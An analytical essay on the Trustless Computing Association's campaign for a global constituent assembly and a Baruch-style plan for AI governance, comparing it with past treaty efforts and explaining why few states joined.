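The thirteen states also had much in common before their delegates met in Philadelphia. They had won a war together, which formally ended only in 1783, and they shared a congress and debts. Most of their political leaders spoke English and had grown up under English law. Article XIII already described their union as "perpetual". The delegates were replacing a weak union with a strong one, whereas the Assembly would have had to create a union among states that had never shared a government.

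The Initiative tried to make this easier by limiting the new organisation to AI and digital communications. The Annapolis report is an awkward source for that idea, because its signatories argued that power over trade reached so far into the rest of government that other parts of the system might have to change too. AI also reaches into defence, trade, policing and public debate. An organisation able to enforce a ban on dangerous AI would need some authority in all of these areas, and states asked to join would realise this. Guerreschi and Savio hoped to extend the model later to climate change and peace, which would make a cautious government even more reluctant to sign.

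The initiative's proponents reply that people have become much better at running constituent assemblies since 1787, citing periodic revision, citizens' assemblies, machine translation and digital tools for transparent debate. These could help, since delegates without a common language could now follow each other's arguments, and regular revision would let a charter keep up with AI.

Recent experience suggests that ratification is the harder problem. In Iceland, an elected group of citizens drafted a constitution in 2011 with the help of online comments from the public. Two-thirds of voters supported it in an advisory referendum, but parliament never adopted it. Chileans elected a convention that had equal numbers of men and women and seats reserved for indigenous peoples, then rejected its draft in 2022 by 62 percent to 38.

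The closest case is the European Convention of 2002 and 2003, which brought together representatives of governments and parliaments to draft a constitution for the EU. French and Dutch voters rejected the resulting treaty in 2005, and it failed because every member state had to ratify it. This supports Guerreschi's objection to unanimity. But many voters did not want to integrate further, even though the EU's members already shared a common market, a parliament and a court.

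Campaigners have also tried to hold constituent assemblies for the whole world. After the Second World War, Henry Usborne, a British Labour MP, campaigned for unofficial elections around the world to choose one delegate per million people for an assembly in Geneva in 1950. Very few places held elections, though Tennessee did. The meeting went ahead with only a handful of elected delegates and did not found any institution.

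The American activist Philip Isely helped to found the World Constitution and Parliament Association in the late 1950s. An assembly it organised in Innsbruck in 1977 adopted a "Constitution for the Federation of Earth", and a "provisional world parliament" first met in Brighton in 1982. No state has ratified the constitution. Both campaigns tried to claim authority from the world's people without first winning over their governments. The Initiative's decision to begin with states was a sensible response to that weakness, but it made the plan depend on finding those states.

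### Sam Altman's "platonic ideal"

The Association found an unexpected modern endorsement of the American model in a March 2023 interview with Sam Altman on the Lex Fridman Podcast (2023). Discussing who should decide what an AI system may say and do, Altman said the "platonic ideal" would be for everyone on Earth to deliberate about the limits, in something like the US Constitutional Convention. Developers would then build the agreed rules into their systems, and countries and users could set their own rules within those limits. He added that the process as described was obviously impractical, and asked how close to it one could get.

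Altman was discussing the rules that AI products should follow, and in that passage he did not propose a new international organisation or a meeting of states to found one. The October 2023 call nevertheless presented his remark as a call for "a global democratic constituent assembly" and announced its conferences as a way of acting on it. In its later open letter to OpenAI, the Trustless Computing Association told Altman that he had called for such an assembly to establish intergovernmental organisations. Guerreschi's *Lessons of the U.S. Constitutional Convention for a democratic governance of AI* again cited him in support of the American model.

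Altman had made other statements in favour of democratic control of AI, so the Association had some reason to approach him. But it featured a passing comparison of his prominently in its case and left out his admission that the idea was impractical. Either way, his opinion would have been weak evidence that states would agree to the idea.

### The International Criminal Court and late joiners

Guerreschi's best example of small states and NGOs leading a treaty effort is the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. In his keynote, he said the World Federalist Movement and "a small state like Trinidad and Tobago" had started a coalition that gathered 1,600 NGOs and led to 124 signatory states.

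This is broadly right. Trinidad and Tobago revived the idea at the UN General Assembly in 1989, hoping for a court that could try drug traffickers. The NGO coalition formed in 1995 under Bill Pace of the World Federalist Movement, who, according to the Association, later supported Guerreschi's 2007 plan. The campaigners worked with a group of about 60 "like-minded" governments, which included middle powers such as Canada and Germany as well as small states. At a conference in Rome in July 1998, 120 states voted for the court's founding treaty, seven voted against and 21 abstained. The court was established in 2002, after 60 states had ratified the treaty. In 2024 it had 124 full members, though more states had signed the treaty.

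The US and China were among the seven countries that voted against creating the court, and neither is a member today. The US signed in 2000 but announced in 2002 that it would not ratify, and it has since imposed sanctions on the court's officials. Russia signed but later withdrew its signature, and India never signed. The campaign therefore shows that a majority can found an institution over the objections of great powers, but after more than two decades those powers still have not joined. The campaign also worked through the UN, which had spent years preparing a draft and convened the conference, whereas the Initiative planned to start outside the UN.

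The International Criminal Court can do useful work without the United States, China or Russia as members. If a member state arrests a war criminal, the trial is worthwhile whether or not China belongs to the court. The court can also try citizens of non-member states for crimes committed in a country that has accepted its jurisdiction. Ukraine had done so before it became a member, which allowed the court to issue a warrant for Vladimir Putin in 2023 over the deportation of Ukrainian children. Nobody has arrested him, but the warrant restricts where he can travel. A treaty banning dangerous AI would have no comparable jurisdiction over American or Chinese data centres if those countries stayed out. Partial membership also wouldn't be enough, because a few countries that refused to join could defeat the ban.

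The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a closer comparison. A coalition of NGOs and non-nuclear states campaigned for it, 122 states adopted it in 2017, and it took effect in 2021. None of the nine countries with nuclear weapons has joined, so the treaty binds only states without them.

Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), an essay on what the Baruch Plan might teach people worried about AI, suggests that targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a partial measure of this sort and the best example of great powers joining late. China and France joined only in 1992. However, the treaty recognised both as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested bombs before 1967. They could therefore join without giving up their weapons, while almost every other country promised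 never to acquire any.

Under terms like those of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the US and China would keep their most advanced AI while other states agreed not to build their own, which is close to the oligarchy the Initiative hoped to prevent. France and China also took 24 years to join that treaty, and Guerreschi warned in 2024 that the dangers of AI might be only a few years away. He later reversed the plan's order to begin with the leaders of the US and China.

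## Who took part, and why few states joined

Guerreschi reversed the order after trying for a year to recruit states, with little success. On 3 April 2024, he wrote in the Trustless Computing Association's *Time to face defeat, renew and regroup, to come back stronger* that seven states and three of the top five US AI companies had shown some interest. But only one small state, which he did not name, had agreed to attend the Initiative's planned summit in Geneva or to join the Initiative. He postponed the summit because it had too few states.

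### Supporters and states

Most of the Initiative's supporters could not commit a government to anything. The table shows how many supporters held each role, though some held more than one.

| Role | Number | What it involved |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers to the Association, April 2024 | 32 | Part-time, unpaid advice |
| People due to speak at the Geneva summit | 39 | A talk or panel |
| Organisations due to speak there | 12 or 13 | A talk or panel |
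| Signatories of the April 2024 Open Call | 40 | Agreeing with the text and promising to promote it |
| Panellists at the June 2024 pre-summit | 11 | A two-hour event |
| NGOs in the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI | 6, later 10 | Campaigning together |
| AI companies in talks | 3 | Discussing the Lab |
| States that showed interest | 7 | Contact with their diplomats |
| States that agreed to take part | 1 | Attending the summit or joining |

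The Trustless Computing Association published the Open Call on 23 April 2024, nearly three weeks after Guerreschi's admission of defeat. The 40 signatories include Guerreschi and the Association's director of partnerships, and several of the others were already its advisers. The best known include Richard Falk, an emeritus professor at Princeton, Elisabetta Trenta, a former Italian defence minister, and Marco Landi, a former president of Apple. Half of the signatories are listed without a job or organisation. They signed by filling in a five-minute form, which created no legal obligation. Nobody signed on behalf of a government, and the list of member organisations was empty.

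The contacts with states were more substantial. In March 2024, the Trustless Computing Association met the UN missions in Geneva of four African and South American states, and three of the four sent their ambassadors. The four states had a combined population of 120 million and sovereign wealth funds worth $130 billion, the kind of capital that was supposed to finance the Lab. The Association was talking to three more delegations, which probably make up the rest of the seven interested states. In early April, the Geneva ambassador of a large regional organisation wrote to express interest. Talks with the three AI companies about joining the Lab had been going on since December 2023.

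The Association named none of these states or companies, and no outside source has confirmed the talks. Even if its account is accurate, a meeting with a UN mission commits a country to very little. Ambassadors in Geneva listen to many proposals, and only their governments could have agreed to found a federal organisation.

### The Geneva summit

The Association first hoped to bring a few states together in autumn 2023, and later planned a summit for 12 and 13 June 2024. About two weeks before Guerreschi admitted defeat, he was still writing that the Association was close to gathering five to seven states, and that attracting dozens more would then be relatively easy.

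In the April post, he wrote that the Association needed a new strategy, serious funding and a paid team before it could proceed. It then set a new summit date of November 2024 without having the money or the staff. According to the Trustless Computing Association's *Funding*, all the work was still voluntary after the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI had formed that summer. The Association needed $80,000 for its work in 2024, including the summit, and $1.5 million over three years. By the end of the year, the Coalition had moved the summit to spring 2025, and there is no sign that it took place.

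On 12 June 2024, the day the summit should have opened, the Association instead held a smaller "pre-summit" online and in Manduria, in southern Italy, at the venue of a side event to that week's G7 summit. The Trustless Computing Association's *Harnessing AI Risk Pre-Summit* (2024) lists 13 panellists, two of whom could not attend. The panels were to discuss whether an intergovernmental constituent assembly could be a better way to make an AI treaty, and whether the Baruch Plan should be the main inspiration for the assembly's mandate.

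The Millennium Project's *Harnessing AI Risk Pre-Summit* (2024), an announcement by a futures research group whose chief executive was on the second panel, supports the Association's account of the programme. The only serving ambassador on the panels was Muhammadou Kah, who represented The Gambia at the UN in Geneva and was also one of the Association's advisers. Nothing shows that Kah had committed his government, so his participation does not establish that The Gambia was willing to join.

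London Futurists, a discussion group whose chair moderated the panels, had announced that the speakers would debate the Initiative's strengths and weaknesses. It is unclear how much they disagreed. The Trustless Computing Association's *Harnessing AI Risk Pre-Summit was held along the G7 Summit in Italy* names the speakers but does not report their arguments, and no independent account has turned up. At least five of the eleven speakers had already signed the Open Call or become advisers. Others had no such tie and were well placed to object. They included Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, and Patrick Roberts of the RAND Corporation, a former US State Department adviser.

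### From states to Trump's circle

The Trustless Computing Association's first coalition, which it announced in *Launch of the Coalition for the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative*, aimed mainly to attract a critical mass of states. In July 2024 the Association convened a second, the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI. This one would gather NGOs first and states afterwards, according to Guerreschi's *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI*.

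The Trustless Computing Association's *Partners* lists five organisations that joined it in the Coalition. The World Federalist Movement brought long experience of treaty campaigns, and PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, brought young volunteers. The European Center for Peace and Development is an educational and research institution. The other two were AITreaty.org, which was not yet an NGO, and the International Congress for the Governance of AI, which was dormant. The Coalition soon grew to ten NGOs, but a few people did most of the work. It lists 13 people who had each given at least 20 hours. Together they gave about 1,800 hours, of which Guerreschi gave 750.

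In January 2025, a month after the Coalition's formal launch, Guerreschi proposed giving the US, China and other powerful states more say in the constituent assembly than it had first offered, citing "geopolitical realism". He still opposed leaving the treaty to Washington and Beijing. He argued that outsiders could not judge the progress of such talks until the text was public, and that other countries would reject very strict bans and inspections they had not helped to write.

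By early 2026, Guerreschi had concluded that "it is all in the hands of two men", Trump and Xi. He argued that even a perfect treaty signed by 100 nations would fail without the US and China. He thought Trump would not join a treaty that others led, and that Xi probably wouldn't either. Since Xi had already called for global AI governance, Guerreschi believed success depended on persuading Trump.

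The Coalition therefore tried to reach about a dozen people who might influence the president, including Vice President JD Vance, Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Pope Leo XIV. It wrote a 356-page memo on their interests and beliefs, with arguments tailored to each. It also pointed out that Baruch had presented his plan on the day Trump was born.

The new strategy addresses superpower holdouts but largely takes China's position for granted. Guerreschi was more wary in his June 2024 keynote, saying that each month without action from Beijing increased the suspicion that its intentions were "just hegemonic". His objections of January 2025 also still apply. The US and China could lead a treaty without writing all of it, but smaller countries would probably have less influence over it than in an assembly where they could vote.

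The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI reports more than 85 contacts from a US tour in October 2025, including 23 staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It hoped that three or four influential people would jointly approach Trump in private before his meeting with Xi, which it expected in April 2026. The presidents met in mid-May, just after the Coalition published an open letter to Trump. They agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). Nothing suggests that the Coalition influenced this agreement, and Guerreschi did not claim credit for it in his later updates.

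Outside observers expected the dialogue to produce much less than a treaty. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommended a modest exchange of technical practices and advised against an arms-control-style deal. In September, the Center for American Progress, a US think tank that wanted the two governments to discuss losing control of AI, wrote that nobody should expect a treaty from that month's planned session. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reported that one consultant thought the two sides might agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier AI model.

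The Coalition held its own roundtable in Washington in September 2026. It had hoped to attract officials from the State Department, the Commerce Department or the White House science office, but it named no participants in its account of the event. It then relaunched the programme as private "Consultations" on what a treaty led by the US and China would look like. By 1 December, it was reporting "working channels" to four of the twelve people it most wanted to reach, without saying who the four were or what a channel was. Earlier updates had counted "pathways" through people who might make an introduction, so a channel may be much less than a conversation with the person.

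The Coalition has done all this on very little money. It reports receiving $70,000, with $60,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in February 2025 and $10,000 that October from Ryan Kidd, who helps run a training programme for AI safety researchers. In early 2026, Guerreschi still gave the total as $60,000, leaving out Kidd's contribution. In mid-2026, he wrote that the Fund had awarded another $45,000, which the Coalition's total does not include. If all three sums arrived, it has received $115,000, enough for about 15 months at its stated spending of $7,500 a month. These are the Coalition's own figures, and no published record from the Fund has been found to confirm them.

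In late 2026, the Coalition was seeking $30,000 for the next 90 days and about $800,000 for the following 18 months. Kidd had said he would explain his grant, but a year later Guerreschi was still asking him to do so. The explanation would have been a rare outside assessment of the project.

### Why so few states joined

Guerreschi's own explanations changed over time. In his April 2024 post, he emphasised the lack of money and paid staff, and also wanted fewer advisers, but ones willing to argue for the Initiative in public. The Open Call later that month stated that the world lacked a better treaty-making process, not political will. That is hard to reconcile with the response from states, since the Association had offered them such a process for months and only one had accepted. By the end of the year, the Coalition's list of likely causes of failure began with competing national interests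 and also included zero-sum thinking and states' belief in their own ideological superiority.

No independent study of why the Initiative failed has turned up, nor any published critique of the Assembly by a specialist in treaties. The little criticism available is mostly from readers commenting on Guerreschi's posts about the later campaign. They doubted that Trump could be persuaded, or that the campaigners had the connections to persuade him. Any explanation of the Initiative's failure has to rely on indirect evidence.

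The Association was short of money. It had one full-time volunteer according to the April post, and two according to its funding page. A paid team could have followed up the Geneva meetings in national capitals, but the Association had reached ambassadors without one, so access was not the main obstacle. The states lost interest when the Association asked them to commit, and a larger budget would not have reduced the commitment it was asking for.

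A government willing to sponsor the plan would probably have helped more. The campaign for the International Criminal Court had such a sponsor in Trinidad and Tobago. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes a more recent example. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted his Canadian counterpart, Mark Carney, about a plan for regulating AI, and within ten minutes Carney replied, "Of course. We're in." The Initiative had nobody who could approach a national leader so directly, and its best diplomatic contact was an ambassador on its own advisory board.

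Even a sympathetic government had good reasons to hesitate. It would have had to give up a good deal of authority in return for a share in a laboratory that did not yet exist. The first states to join would also have risked annoying the US or China, on which many of them depend, before knowing whether anyone would follow. Guerreschi expected others to join easily once a few had signed, but that also gave each state a reason to wait.

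Some evidence suggests that governments also had different priorities. The organisers of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance collected more than 1,500 written submissions before it took place in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with developing their own skills and infrastructure) first, while most other groups put safety first. The Initiative offered capacity through the Lab, but a state could not count on getting it.

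The offer was weaker still without the US and China. There is no record of either responding to the Initiative, and the joint-entry rule required both. The US holds about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent, according to UN scientific panel figures that Tanner and colleagues cite. An organisation without them would have started with at most a tenth of the total.

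In 2024, states also had other forums to choose from, such as the AI safety summits in Britain and South Korea and the Council of Europe's treaty on AI. These required much less of the states that took part, and governments could join them without giving up a veto.

The later forums show what states will agree to. All 193 UN members could take part in the Global Dialogue in Geneva, which has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The 40 experts on the UN's scientific panel serve in a personal capacity (UN News, 2026), and the panel deliberately made no policy recommendations. The UN also depends on its members' willingness to act. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, described it as "always the sum of 193 member states", a remark that Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, calls one of the most honest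 admissions of the AI summit. In November, the UN Secretary-General urged countries to establish AI safeguards within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026).

China and the US both recruited more states than the Initiative did. In July, 29 countries signed the agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which China presents as a platform for cooperation on innovation. Pax Silica, a non-binding US initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, had 24 signatories. The Netherlands joined it in June, although Guerreschi had hoped to use the Dutch company ASML as leverage against the superpowers. Unlike the Initiative, both projects had the backing of a superpower and let members keep control of their own AI policy.

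Smaller groups have also formed. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Sundeep Waslekar, who spoke at the 2024 pre-summit, heads the Strategic Foresight Group. The group now proposes a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks. According to *The Essential Convergence* (2026), GCSP's announcement of an event in Geneva on the first day of the UN dialogue, the group's report starts from what states are already doing about these risks.

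The plan that Støre and Carney discussed comes closest to the Initiative's original strategy. In September 2026, Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, suggested a global supervisory regime for AI, and Carney proposed an international body for "technology stability". France's president, Emmanuel Macron, was also involved. Zeff and colleagues report that these leaders consider the US reluctant to deal with the risks. So a few middle powers were trying to start without the US, as Guerreschi had urged in 2023. About a year before this effort, his Coalition had turned from recruiting states to lobbying the people around Trump.
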